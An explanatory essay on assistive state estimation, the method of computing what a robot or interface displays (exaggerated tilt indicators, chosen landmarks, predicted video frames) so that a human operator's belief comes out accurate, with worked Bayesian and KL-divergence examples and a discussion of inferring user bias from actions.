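# Choosing what a robot shows a person so that the person's estimate of the world comes out right

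## The problem: people misread what they are shown in predictable ways

People who steer a machine through a screen act on their reading of it, which is often wrong in predictable ways. In the video game Lunar Lander, for example, the player fires left and right thrusters to bring a spacecraft down upright, but players tend to land it tilted. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, guessed that players underestimate the tilt. They wrote an assistant, software that could turn the tilt indicator on the screen but change nothing else. The assistant turned the indicator further than the craft had tilted, and players then kept the craft more level.

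The same idea could apply to someone driving a car over a phone network, flying a drone by camera, or finding their way through a building by spoken directions. An optimised display shows such a person whatever will make their belief as accurate as possible, which may differ from the unaltered sensor reading that a plain display shows. Reddy and colleagues call their method for computing what to show assistive state estimation (ASE).

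### State, observation and belief

The state is the set of facts about the world that matter for the task. An observation is what a person or machine receives about the state, such as an image, a dial reading or a spoken message. A belief is the set of probabilities that the person or machine assigns to the possible states. *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Reddy, 2022) describes someone searching for a herd of animals with a camera drone. The state includes where the drone is, which way it points and how many animals are nearby. The operator observes only the camera image, forms a belief from it, and pushes the joystick according to that belief.

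Bayes' rule gives the correct way to change a belief after an observation. It multiplies the prior probability of each state by how likely the observation is in that state, then rescales the products so that they add up to one.

Suppose someone is driving a small robot over rubble by camera (the numbers here are invented). Before looking at the picture, the driver thinks there is an 80% chance that the robot is on level ground and a 20% chance that it is on a steep slope. The picture looks flat. Level ground looks flat on camera 90% of the time, but a steep slope does too 60% of the time, because the camera tilts with the robot. Multiplying gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for level ground and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for a steep slope, so the chance of a steep slope given the picture is 0.12 / (0.72 + 0.12), or about 14%.

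Now suppose the driver thinks that a steep slope would look flat only 5% of the time. The product for steep falls to 0.01, and the driver puts the chance of a steep slope at 0.01 / 0.73, or about 1.4%. The error comes from the driver's wrong idea of how slopes look through that camera, not from the arithmetic, so it will recur with every picture.

This makes the error a bias, meaning that it is systematic and therefore predictable. Noise would push the estimate up on one occasion and down on the next, so looking again would help. It does not help this driver, because a second flat-looking picture, counted as separate evidence, takes the correct figure to 10% and the driver's to less than 0.1%. A machine given the mistaken 5% could work out the direction and size of the driver's error in advance. If the error were pure noise, the machine could only make the picture clearer.

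Perception researchers model the senses as doing something close to this kind of inference, though nobody does these sums while driving. The model accounts for some dangerous illusions. *Toward a neuroergonomic understanding of spatial disorientation* (Carriot, Mackrous and colleagues, 2026) reviews one that affects pilots. The inner-ear organs that sense gravity respond in much the same way to leaning back as to speeding up. On the ground, long accelerations without anything to look at are rare, so "leaning back" is usually the better guess. When an aircraft accelerates in cloud or darkness, that guess is wrong, and the pilot feels as if the nose is rising and may push it down. The review describes such illusions as predictable results of a strategy that works well in ordinary life.

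### Tilt and distance

Brink, Keramidas and colleagues (2023), in *Factors of significance for the ability of fighter pilots*, measured errors in perceived tilt directly. They put twelve fighter pilots in the dark gondola of a centrifuge, which leaned by 25°, 56° or 66°, and asked them to align a glowing line with the horizon as they imagined it. The group averages were all too small, ranging from 12° to 21° for the 25° tilt, 30° to 38° for the 56° tilt and 38° to 52° for the 66° tilt. People with no flying experience do worse, typically indicating 30–40% of the real tilt.

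The averages don't show how much individual pilots differed. At a tilt of 66°, one pilot set the line to 16°, 5°, 25° and 33°, far too low every time. Another set it to 66°, 61°, 63° and 71°, which hardly needs correcting. A third set it to 37° and 57° in one session, then 2° and 6° about six months later. A display that exaggerated tilt by a fixed amount would help the first pilot and mislead the second, and its effect on the third is hard to predict. So the machine needs a user model, which describes how a given person turns observations into beliefs. The study makes the guess about Lunar Lander players more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because the pilots felt the tilt in their bodies and the players read it off a screen.

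Operators of ground robots cannot feel the robot tilt. *Attitude Perception of an Unmanned Ground Vehicle* (Corujeira, Silva and Ventura, 2018) describes how a camera fixed to the robot makes a slope look flat. In one set of trials it cites, every accident was a rollover, and the operators said afterwards that they had had no sign of the danger.

People also misjudge distance, at least in virtual-reality headsets. *Perceiving distance in virtual reality*, a review by Creem-Regehr, Stefanucci and Bodenheimer (2023), reports that people judged distances at 74% of the intended value on average in 78 articles from 1993 to 2012, and at about 82% in the newest headsets. The size of the error depends on how the judgment is measured. In the real world, people who look at a target and then walk to it without being able to see stop at roughly the right place, but they underestimate the distance to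 the same kind of target when they estimate it in metres. *Measuring eye vergence angle in extended reality* reports a similar difference inside the headset. Spoken estimates of the distance to virtual-reality objects were 27% too short, while the angle between the two eyes closely matched the true distance.

This complicates the idea of an optimised display, because it suggests that a person may not hold a single belief about a distance. A display tuned to make people's spoken estimates accurate might make the distance they walk less accurate.

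### Delay, overload and gaps in the map

When video arrives late, people tend to act on it as if it were current. Beech, Stanton Fraser and Gilchrist (2025), in *Visuomotor adaptation to constant and varying delays in a target acquisition task*, had 32 students move a mouse whose cursor trailed the hand by an average of 167 milliseconds more than usual. People stop the hand when they see the cursor on the target, but by then the hand has passed it. The students overshot less with practice. Once the delay was gone, they overshot less often than they had before the experiment and tended to stop short. This bias has a clear direction but changes as the person learns, so a user model can go out of date.

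A remote driver faces the same problem with more at stake. Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025), in *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, explain that the driver's estimate of the vehicle's position and heading differs from the true one, especially in curves. In a simulation they review, half a second of delay cut speed by 30% and increased deviation from the path by 148%. In their own simulated city, though, 29 students drove about as well with a delay of 150 milliseconds as with 50, so there was little for a better display to correct.

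Overload is a different sort of failure, because the observation may never affect the person's belief. Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*, had twenty students guide simulated aircraft while listening for an occasional tone that stood for an alarm. The students missed 28.76% of these tones when they guided one aircraft and 46.21% when they guided two. The number of other aircraft cluttering the screen made no difference, so the mental work of steering, which included calculating headings, seems to have used up their attention. The second aircraft always appeared in the second half of a run, so tiredness may explain part of the rise. Either way, a machine could assume that a person can take in only so much at a time, and limit what it shows.

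People's mental maps are also incomplete. Zhao, Simpson and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the effects of geographic scale on spatial learning*, taught people a virtual maze with nine landmarks and asked them to point to the landmarks from places along the route. Many of their errors clustered around a wrong direction, the one a person would choose after forgetting a turn or a stretch of the path. This is a bias, because if we know which turn a person has forgotten, we can calculate where they will point.

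Other regularities are less useful. Long, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Environment geometry alters sequential route learning and its integration into cognitive maps*, tested 75 people and found that they remembered object locations less well towards the end of a route and in the narrow end of a trapezoid-shaped space. This predicts where errors will be large, but not their direction. A spoken guide could therefore use it to decide when to offer more help, but not to shift a reading by the right amount.

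### What one can do about a bias

The easiest response is to warn the person, as the words engraved on some car mirrors do. But the person still has to work out how much to correct and remember to do it. A warning also does little for someone who hasn't noticed anything wrong, and Carriot and colleagues think the most dangerous illusions may be the ones a pilot accepts as reality.

Training works better in some cases. Creem-Regehr and colleagues report that walking around a virtual space with open eyes improves later judgements of distance in it, and that the improvement sometimes carries over to judgements of size. Pilots train a great deal, and in one experiment that Carriot and colleagues describe, they flew better after repeated simulator sessions but still failed to recognise the illusion acting on them.

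A machine can also take over part of the action, an approach engineers call shared autonomy. Reddy develops it alongside the work on displays. The software infers where the person is trying to go and adjusts the controls to get there. This can help with errors that a more accurate picture of the present would not fix, as when a player sees the lander's position correctly but misjudges what the thruster will do. The drawbacks are that the software must infer what the person wants and the person gives up some control.

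An assistant can change the display without changing the controls. Reddy and colleagues stress that it also doesn't need to know the person's current task, because an accurate belief is useful whatever the task is. This assumes that people decide sensibly once their beliefs are right, which is not always true.

A display can help while still matching the sensor reading. In a study that Corujeira and colleagues cite, 11 of 19 people tipped a robot into an unstable position when they had only the usual screen, compared with 5 of 19 when the screen also showed the robot's posture. But extra or better information does not always help. In another study, a camera that stayed level with gravity, so that a slope looked like a slope, prevented rollovers no better than a fixed camera with an ordinary tilt gauge. *Supporting dynamic change detection* describes a table of recent changes that was meant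 to help people in a simulated air traffic control task but made them worse at noticing changes. These failures are part of the case for fitting the display to the person's errors.

### Selection, rescaling and replacement

Selection means choosing which true facts to show. Reddy and colleagues imagine a phone that guides a blind person through a building and can mention one object at a time. "There is a wall ahead" is true almost everywhere, so it barely helps the person work out where they are. Mentioning a landmark visible from only one spot lets them work out their location, if they know where the landmark is. Even when every message is true, the person can still draw the wrong conclusion.

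Rescaling means changing the size of a reading, as with the tilt indicator in Lunar Lander. If the craft leans by 10° and the indicator leans by 15°, the indicator is wrong by the ordinary standard for instruments. The exaggeration works because the player takes the display at face value. A player who knew about the exaggeration and mentally subtracted it would lose the benefit.

Replacement means showing a computed picture in place of the sensor's. When the video from a car is late, software can predict where the car is by now and draw that view. The drawn view is false as a record, because no camera took it, but it may well be closer to the present scene than the real, outdated frame. It can also be badly wrong, since it will leave out a pedestrian who stepped out after the last real frame. Some designs avoid replacing the video. The predictive display that Musicant and colleagues tested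 drew the vehicle's expected position on top of it as a black extension of the car, so that the driver could tell the prediction from the video.

It is hard to establish whether altered displays improve people's beliefs, because nobody can observe a belief directly. Mathematics can prove that a display is the best one for a reader who errs in a stated way, but not that any real person errs that way. An experimenter can read a simulated user's belief directly from the program, but the program makes only the errors that someone wrote into it. Experiments with people show whether they steer, land or navigate better, but not why, and Reddy and colleagues concede that their players may have improved for some reason other than more accurate beliefs. The everyday use of instruments that depart from the plain reading shows that people can tolerate such displays, but without a plain instrument for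 comparison, nobody can measure how much the departure helps. Surveys record what people say they would accept, which may differ from what they would tolerate at the controls. Even when a display works, whether it is right to correct someone's belief by altering what they see is a moral question that none of this evidence can settle.

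## How the display is computed

Each time a new sensor reading arrives, the assistant in assistive state estimation (ASE) works out its belief about the state. It then predicts what the person would believe after seeing each possible display, and shows the one that would bring the person's belief closest to its own.

The driver on the rubble gave a steep slope a 1.4% chance when the right figure was about 14%. The assistant could redraw the picture with a slight lean, which the driver thinks turns up 6% of the time on level ground and 4% of the time on a steep slope (these numbers are also invented). The products are 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.048 for level and 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008 for steep, so the driver would now give a steep slope a chance of 0.008 / 0.056, or about 14%. The camera never recorded a leaning picture, but showing one gives the driver the right belief because the driver thinks a slight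 lean is one and a half times as likely on level ground as on a steep slope, which is the true ratio for a flat picture.

### Tracking a changing state

The state keeps changing, so the assistant applies Bayes' rule over and over, and each belief becomes the starting point for the next. Reddy and colleagues use the standard formula:

$$b(s_t \mid o_{0:t}, a_{0:t-1}) \;\propto\; p^{\text{obs}}(o_t \mid s_t) \int p^{\text{dyn}}(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\, b(s_{t-1} \mid o_{0:t-1}, a_{0:t-2})\, ds_{t-1}$$

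Here $s_t$ is the state at time step $t$, $o_t$ is the observation, and $a_t$ is the person's action. The subscript $0{:}t$ means all steps from the start through $t$. The left-hand side is the probability the assistant assigns to state $s_t$, given every observation so far and every earlier action.

The last factor on the right is the assistant's belief one step ago. $p^{\text{dyn}}$ (for "dynamics") is the probability that the action $a_{t-1}$ turns the old state into the new one. The integral adds up the product of these two over all the states the world could have been in a step ago, and becomes an ordinary sum when there are only a few. $p^{\text{obs}}$ is the probability of the new observation in each state. The equation uses $\propto$ ("proportional to") because the results still need rescaling.

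For instance, a robot is known to be at the start of a corridor when the driver presses forward. The wheels slip 20% of the time, so before the assistant uses the camera, it gives a 20% chance that the robot is still at the start and an 80% chance that it has moved to the next spot. The camera then shows a door, which is visible 30% of the time from the start and 90% of the time from the next spot. Multiplying the two probabilities for each position gives 0.06 for the start and 0.72 for the next spot, so the chance that the robot has moved is 0.72 / (0.06 + 0.72), or about 92%.

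The person's versions of $p^{\text{obs}}$ and $p^{\text{dyn}}$ may differ from the assistant's, and the person works from what the assistant has shown them, not from the raw readings.

### Measuring the gap between two beliefs

The assistant chooses the display $\tilde{o}_t$ as follows:

$$\tilde{o}_t = \arg\min_{o' \in \Omega}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big( b(s_t \mid o_{0:t}, a_{0:t-1}) \;\Big\|\; \hat{b}_H(s_t \mid \tilde{o}_{0:t-1},\, o',\, a_{0:t-1}) \Big)$$

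The set $\Omega$ contains every display the assistant may show, and $o'$ is one candidate from it. The belief $b$ is the assistant's own. The belief $\hat{b}_H$ is the user model's prediction of what the person (the $H$ stands for "human") would believe after all the earlier displays $\tilde{o}_{0:t-1}$, the candidate $o'$ and their own past actions. "Arg min" picks the candidate with the smallest value of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the KL divergence. For two beliefs $p$ and $q$ this is

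$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_s p(s) \ln \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ is zero when the assistant's belief $p$ and the person's belief $q$ agree exactly, and it grows as $q$ gives less probability to states that are likely under $p$. If the assistant is certain of the state, the divergence reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability that the person gives to that state.

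The order of the two beliefs in the formula matters. Suppose the assistant puts the chance of level ground at 90% and of a steep slope at 10%. An undecided driver scores 0.37, while a driver who is certain of level ground scores infinity, because they have ruled out something that may be true. Swapping the beliefs would reverse the ranking, giving 0.51 for the undecided driver and 0.11 for the certain one. The order that Reddy and colleagues chose therefore favours displays that leave people unsure over ones that make them wrongly certain, which seems sensible for someone steering a vehicle.

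After the person sees the display and acts, the state changes, a new reading arrives, and the cycle repeats. At the end of a run, the assistant asks the person what they were trying to do and refits the user model to their actions.

### Selection: which landmark to mention

A phone is guiding someone who thinks they are equally likely to be in any of four places. A plant is visible from two of the places and a gym machine from only one. The person is standing where both are visible, and the phone has their location. We assume that when the person hears an object's name, they rule out the places where they think it can't be seen.

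"Plant" leaves two equally likely places, so the divergence is −ln(1/2) = 0.69. "Gym machine" leaves only the right place, so the divergence is 0. But if the person doesn't know where the gym machine stands, they learn nothing from its name about where they are. They still give the true place a probability of one quarter, so the divergence is −ln(1/4) = 1.39.

| Message | Person knows where both objects are | Person doesn't know where the gym machine is |
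|---|---|---|
| "Plant" | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| "Gym machine" | 0 | 1.39 |

The best message for one person is the worst for the other, so an assistant without a good user model would keep mentioning the gym machine to someone who gets nothing from it.

If the listener read everything correctly and never tired, there would be no reason to leave out either the plant or the gym machine. In *Simultaneous Perception-Action Design via Invariant Finite Belief Sets*, Hibbard, Tanaka and Topcu (2021) make the equivalent point about a machine choosing what its own sensors should pick up. Without a penalty on perception, a complete and noise-free measurement is always optimal, so they add a penalty for information. Reddy and colleagues set a hard limit instead. In some of their user models, the person ignores any observation that contains more than one item. Under such a model, "plant and gym machine" would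 score 1.39, the same as saying nothing.

The assistant can find the best message by scoring every possible one. One of Reddy and colleagues' tasks has 78 objects and 100 combinations of position and heading, so a full search takes only a few thousand small calculations. When the assistant reveals an image one row of pixels at a time, it has at most 28 rows to compare.

The same reasoning applies when a robot tells people about its own plans. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), a robot picks the message that best distinguishes its real plan from the others the listener might have in mind. The most informative messages were usually about the end of the plan, such as which exit the robot was heading for, because people could work out much of the rest from that.

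The ASE formula doesn't require the message to be true. With an accurate listener this makes no difference, because naming an object that can't be seen from the listener's true position would make them rule that position out, and the divergence would be infinite. But if the person wrongly remembers a fountain as standing where they are, saying "fountain" would lead them to their true position, and the formula would select it. A designer who wants only true messages has to leave the false ones out of $\Omega$.

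### When the state is a continuous quantity

A car's position and heading can take any value, and its camera image contains thousands of pixels, so the sums soon become unmanageable. For such cases Reddy and colleagues replace the list of probabilities with a bell curve:

$$b(s_t \mid o_{0:t}, a_{0:t-1}) = \mathcal{N}\big(s_t;\; \mu = f(o_{0:t}, a_{0:t-1}),\; \Sigma = \sigma^2 I\big)$$

$\mathcal{N}$ is the normal distribution, with centre $\mu$ and spread $\Sigma$. The function $f$, called a state encoder, takes all the observations and actions so far and returns a best guess at the state as a list of numbers. It can be a neural network trained on recordings, in which case nobody has to write down how the state changes or what observations each state produces. The term $\sigma^2 I$ means that the distribution is equally wide in every direction.

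When the person's bell curve is as wide as the assistant's, the KL divergence becomes

$$\frac{\lVert f - f_H \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $f_H$ is the person's best guess. The best display is then the one that brings the person's best guess nearest to the assistant's. This is much easier to compute, but the fixed width hides one kind of error. Someone whose best guess is right but who is far too sure of it would score a perfect zero, and the assistant would see nothing to correct.

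### Rescaling: how far to turn the indicator

Suppose a person perceives 70% of whatever tilt the indicator shows, and the craft is tilted by 7°. If the indicator shows the true tilt, the person believes it is 4.9°. For the person to believe 7°, the indicator has to show 7 / 0.7 = 10°. The assistant finds this value by running its user model backwards, from the belief the person should have to the display that would produce it.

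How well this correction works depends on how accurate the 70% figure is. Someone who perceives 90% of the tilt would be shown 10° and believe the tilt was 9°, which is 2° too much, while the plain display would have left them only 0.7° short. This amount of exaggeration helps anyone who perceives less than about 82% of the tilt and makes everyone else's estimate worse.

In Lunar Lander, Reddy and colleagues use an S-shaped curve in place of a fixed percentage:

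$$\text{believed tilt} = -180^\circ + 360^\circ \times \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_0 + \theta_1 o)}}$$

The indicator's angle is $o$, and the numbers $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ describe the individual player. If $\theta_0$ is zero and $\theta_1$ makes small tilts look 70% of their size, the indicator must again show about 10° for a lean of 7°, and it must show 141° for a lean of 90°. No setting is enough for a lean beyond 109°, because this player would read even an upside-down indicator as a lean of only 109°.

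The curve also doesn't match the reason for using it very well. Reddy and colleagues suppose that severe tilts are easier to notice than slight ones. But when $\theta_0$ is zero and the curve shrinks small tilts, it shrinks large ones by an even greater proportion. This probably matters little for a player who keeps the craft nearly level, but it means the correction for large tilts rests on a doubtful guess about how people see them.

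### Replacement: drawing the present from an old picture

In Reddy and colleagues' driving game, the picture froze for a quarter of a second at a time, and people steered as if the frozen picture were current. The user model is therefore a copy of the assistant's state encoder without the marker that identifies old frames. For someone who treats every frame as current, the best display is a frame that matches the present state of the game.

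When the video is up to date, the assistant shows it unchanged. Otherwise, it has to predict the current frame. It starts with the last fresh frame and the steering command that the person gave next, and predicts the frame that follows. It then treats this prediction as a camera frame, adds the next command, and repeats until it reaches the present. A second network turns the result into a picture.

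Real driving video is harder to predict than that game's small, simple picture seen from above. Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation*, tested five publicly released video-generating models on footage from a driving simulator. Each model had to continue a clip by eight frames, or about half a second. The operator's screen would then show the frame that matched the current delay, so one prediction could serve any delay up to that length. At 15 frames per second, a model has 67 milliseconds per frame to keep up. No model was at once accurate, stable across the eight frames and fast enough, and larger models were not reliably better.

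Khalil and Kwon used the models as released, with no extra training on driving, so a specialised model might well do better. The models also received only past frames, without the steering commands that the ASE assistant receives. If the driver has just turned the wheel, the past frames don't show it. The test measured the average error per pixel, which Khalil and Kwon acknowledge is a coarse guide to usefulness. A missing pedestrian might occupy very few pixels and so add little to the average.

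### When the assistant is wrong or the display can't help

The ASE formula treats any gap between the assistant's belief and the person's as the person's mistake. Suppose a faulty sensor reads 10° when the craft leans by 7°, and the person perceives only 70% of the tilt shown. A plain display would show 10°, and the person would believe 7°, which happens to be right. The optimised display would show 14.3°, and the person would wrongly believe 10°. Reddy and colleagues note that the assistant doesn't have to be perfect, only more accurate than the person. This is easier in a video game, where the software can read the exact tilt, than on a real slope, where the driver may have noticed something the sensors missed.

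Other errors remain even when the assistant is right. If the person doesn't know where any of the visible objects are, every message in the landmark example scores 1.39. A better tilt indicator also won't help someone who never looks at it.

Reddy separates errors of perception from errors of planning, and a wrong idea of how the robot moves can cause both. A driver who thinks the robot is slower than it is will misjudge where it is now, because the driver's model of its motion, $p^{\text{dyn}}$, is part of the belief update. A new display can correct this error, but it can't correct the driver's misjudgement of where the next push of the joystick will take the robot.

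Correcting only one of two errors can make a person's actions worse. A player might perceive 70% of the tilt and also think the thrusters have only 70% of their real strength. When the craft tilts by 10°, this player believes the tilt is 7°, fires hard enough to correct 10°, and levels the craft. If the display corrected only the belief about the tilt, the same player would fire hard enough to correct 14.3° and tip the craft the other way.

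### Accurate beliefs or good actions

The assistant could instead choose whatever display leads the person to act well. Buehler and Weisswange (2020), in *Theory of Mind based Communication for Human Agent Cooperation*, take this approach. Their assistant knows the person's goal, in the form of a reward for each move, and chooses its messages to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\tau} \big(R_H + R_{\text{comm}}\big)\Big]$$

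Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, the sum runs over the remaining time steps $\tau$, $R_H$ is the person's reward, and $R_{\text{comm}}$ is a negative number that represents the bother of receiving a message. To predict the reward, the assistant has to predict how each message would change the person's belief and what she would then do.

They demonstrate it with a simulated person who walks through a small grid towards a goal. Each move subtracts one point from the score and each message subtracts 1.5, so a message has to save at least two moves to be worthwhile. The person may be wrong about where she is, where the goal is and whether a door is open. In one case she thinks a closed door is open. The assistant can't tell at first, but her second right turn, towards the door, reveals her mistake, and the assistant tells her that the door is closed. In another case she is about to see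 the closed door for herself, so the assistant stays silent. ASE doesn't penalize messages, so it would have no reason to stay silent there.

In another case, the person is wrong about where the goal is and doesn't know whether the door is open (it is closed). If the assistant told her the true goal, she would go and check the door first, and end up worse off than if she had stayed mistaken. ASE would probably still tell her the goal. If she gave the true goal a 5% chance and thought the door equally likely to be open or closed, naming the goal would cut the divergence by 3.0, while mentioning the door would cut it by only 0.69. But ASE could mention the door one step later, so she might not make a long detour.

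A score based on actions also doesn't measure whether the person's beliefs are true. Buehler and Weisswange raise the possibility of "white lies", false messages that are easier to communicate than the truth and have the same good effect on behaviour. They add that these could damage trust and are ethically controversial, and the assistant in their example sends only true messages. ASE can also show a false reading, but only to produce a belief that the assistant thinks is true. If a driver judges speed correctly but brakes late, an action-based display might overstate the speed to make the driver brake sooner, while ASE would leave the speedometer reading unchanged.

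*GOMA* (Ying, Jha and colleagues, 2024) proposes something in between. Its assistant shares a fact only if it would change the person's plan. The score is the KL divergence between the plan the person would follow after hearing the fact and the plan they would follow otherwise, minus a penalty $C$ for speaking. Silence scores zero. If someone looking for a glass is equally likely to try the fridge or the cabinet, telling them the right one scores 0.69 − $C$. A fact about something they don't need scores −$C$, so the assistant doesn't share it. This avoids many unneeded messages, but the score measures how much the plan changes, not whether it improves. Telling Buehler and Weisswange's walker the true goal would change her plan a good deal, so it could score well.

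Matching beliefs makes the most sense when the goal is unknown to the assistant or keeps changing, as when someone is exploring with a drone. An action-based score is better when the goal is clear and interruptions are very disruptive, or when the person plans badly in a way the assistant can model, like the player who misjudged the thrusters.

ASE still depends partly on the task, because somebody has to decide what counts as part of the state. The KL divergence doesn't weight errors by how dangerous they are, so if the state included everything in view, the assistant might correct a large error about the scenery before a small one about a tree ahead. In Lunar Lander, Reddy and colleagues reduced the state to the craft's angle, a choice that already reflects a lot about what the player needs to do.

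### One step at a time or a plan

ASE picks the best display for the current moment without considering what it will show next, which can be a mistake when messages build on each other. For example, a person is standing still in one of eight equally likely places. The lamp is visible from three of the places, and the sofa and the piano from four each. ASE mentions the lamp first because that leaves a divergence of 1.10, compared with 1.39 for the sofa or the piano. However, the sofa and the piano are visible together only from the true place. Counting the true place, two places have a view of both the lamp and the sofa, and two have a view of both the lamp and the piano. After "lamp", either of the other messages still leaves two places and a divergence of 0.69, whereas "sofa" followed by "piano" would reduce the divergence to zero. The lamp is still the better start if the person has to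 act right after the first message.

The computation needed grows quickly as the robot looks further ahead. With 78 objects there are almost 3 billion possible sequences of five messages. Miura and Zilberstein (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, studied a related problem, in which a machine communicates through its own movements. A self-driving car might brake early, for example, to show a pedestrian that it is going to stop. The machine plans a series of moves, and its reward depends on what the observer believes. They proved that finding the best plan is PSPACE-complete, even when the observer reasons by Bayes' rule. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and computer scientists generally expect the time needed for such problems to grow exponentially with their size. An exact search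 failed to finish some of their small test problems within an hour. An approximate search that samples possible futures improved on plans that ignored the observer in every problem but one, where no improvement was possible.

Their framework allows any rule for how the observer forms beliefs, so in principle a designer could use a model of a biased person. But it assumes that the observer sees everything and that the fact to be conveyed stays the same, which doesn't suit a craft whose tilt changes every second. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) allows for an observer who sees only part of what happens and a fact that changes along the way. The machine still has to know exactly what the observer has seen.

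Planning ahead helps when there are few messages and the person combines them, as with a spoken guide. It does not help in the Lunar Lander model, where the player's belief depends only on where the indicator points now, so the best display at each moment is also the best in the long run.

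## Learning a person's bias from their actions

To correct for a player who perceives 70% of the tilt, the assistant first has to learn that percentage. It can't observe the player's belief, only what the screen showed and which thruster the player fired. To infer the belief from these, Reddy and colleagues assume that people act sensibly given what they believe. After each run, they ask the player what the goal was and work out how a competent player with that goal would act in each state. Then they look for the bias that makes the player's actual choices most likely.

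For a candidate bias $\theta$, the probability of an action is

$$p(a_t \mid o_{0:t}, a_{0:t-1}; \theta) = \int \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; b_\theta(s_t \mid o_{0:t}, a_{0:t-1})\, ds_t$$

Here $b_\theta$ is the belief that someone with this bias would hold after everything the screen has shown them. The policy $\pi$ gives the probability that a person with the stated goal takes action $a_t$ if the state is $s_t$. The fitting step then picks the bias with the highest total score over the set $\mathcal{D}$ of recorded runs $\tau$:

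$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}} \sum_t \log p(a_t \mid o_{0:t}, a_{0:t-1}; \theta)$$

In an invented example, a phone is guiding someone who could be in the lobby or the library. The correct turn is left from the lobby and right from the library, and people who know where they are turn the correct way 95% of the time. The phone gives a message mentioning a gym machine that is visible only from the lobby. Let $\theta$ be 1 if the message makes the person certain they are in the lobby and 0 if it leaves them undecided. Their belief that they are in the lobby is then 0.5 + 0.5$\theta$, and by the first formula they turn left with probability 0.5 + 0.45$\theta$.

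If the person turns left on five of eight such occasions, $\theta$ = 1 gives their choices a probability of 0.95⁵ × 0.05³, or about 0.0001. With $\theta$ = 0 the probability is 0.5⁸, or about 0.004, which is 40 times higher. The best fit is $\theta$ ≈ 0.28. But eight turns are very little evidence, because someone who learned nothing from the phone would still have more than a one-in-three chance of turning left at least five times.

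The first formula also makes the questionable assumption that people who are unsure pick one state at random, in proportion to their belief, and then do the right thing for that state. A driver who believes there is a 14% chance of a steep slope would therefore brake about 14% of the time. But a careful driver with the same belief might brake every time, because a rollover is much worse than a short stop. Fitting the formula to that driver's actions would wrongly imply that the driver was certain of the slope.

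### The form of the user model

Someone has to choose which kinds of bias the fit can consider. In their navigation game, Reddy and colleagues represented bias with a single number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight players give to 26 particular objects. They had left these objects off the players' maps, so they knew the correct value was 0, and the fit produced that value. This is a good but easy check on the fitting step, because the model contained exactly the bias they had created.

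For Lunar Lander they used the S-shaped curve, which has two numbers for each player. Nobody knew the right answer there.

Modelling the bias with a neural network requires the fewest assumptions about it. Reddy and colleagues used a network that keeps a running summary of 32 numbers to model a simulated reader, a program that reads handwritten digits row by row. They trained the policy together with the belief model, so they had to infer from the same actions both what the reader believed and how it chose. The learned model needed many recorded runs before it gave better help than assuming that the reader processed the rows as the assistant did.

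### A gentle pilot looks like a pilot who misjudges the tilt

Suppose a pilot's correction is $k$ times the tilt they perceive, and the tilt they perceive is $g$ times the tilt on the indicator. Then

$$\text{correction} = k \times g \times \text{shown tilt}$$

The actions reveal only the product $kg$. A pilot who perceives only 70% of the tilt and corrects all of what they perceive has $k$ = 1 and $g$ = 0.7. A pilot who perceives the tilt correctly but prefers to correct 70% of it at a time has $k$ = 0.7 and $g$ = 1. Both make a 7° correction when the craft tilts by 10°.

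An assistant that assumes firm steering will conclude that both pilots perceive 70% of the tilt, and will turn the indicator to 14.3°.

| | Firm pilot who perceives 70% | Gentle pilot who perceives correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain display (10°): believed tilt | 7° | 10° |
| Plain display: correction | 7° | 7° |
| Exaggerated display (14.3°): believed tilt | 10° | 14.3° |
| Exaggerated display: correction | 10° | 10° |

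The exaggeration improves both pilots' landings equally, but it corrects the firm pilot's belief and makes the gentle pilot's belief false. Observing more landings would not distinguish the two pilots, and neither would trying other amounts of exaggeration, because $k$ and $g$ always appear multiplied together. A third pilot who sees the tilt correctly and wants to remove all of it, but overestimates the thrusters, could also make the same corrections.

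This problem is severe in the Lunar Lander experiment. Reddy and colleagues describe the competent player's policy as a fixed rule: fire the right thruster if the craft leans one way and the left thruster if it leans the other. A player who perceives 70% of the tilt and one who perceives all of it would fire the same thruster every time. Under that rule, actions can show which angle a player takes for level, but not what fraction of the tilt the player perceives. The fitting software would need a smoother rule, perhaps one in which the chance of firing grows with the believed tilt. The steepness of that growth would then act as $k$, so the size of the learned exaggeration would depend on the steepness the programmer chose. The learned curves differed from player to player, and some of that variation may come from how decisively people played.

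### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved more generally that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The reward function gives the value a person places on each action in each state, and the planner turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. A player who keeps landing at an angle may want to land level but misjudge the tilt, may want to land at an angle and be very good at it, or may want nothing and press keys out of habit.

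Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't rule out wrong explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Once a program can reproduce the behaviour, adding that the person wants to do exactly this takes very little extra code, so such empty explanations are among the simplest. Reversing a sensible explanation, so that the person wants the opposite and always chooses badly, also adds almost no length. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the explanation most people would accept is longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation.

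More observation doesn't help, since the proof already assumes the observer can predict everything the person will do. The observer has to add an assumption about what people want or how well they reason, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. ASE makes two such assumptions. The first is that the player's stated goal is their real one, which rules out the player who likes landing at an angle. The second is that the player steers almost perfectly given their belief, which leads ASE to mistake the gentle pilot for one who misjudges the tilt.

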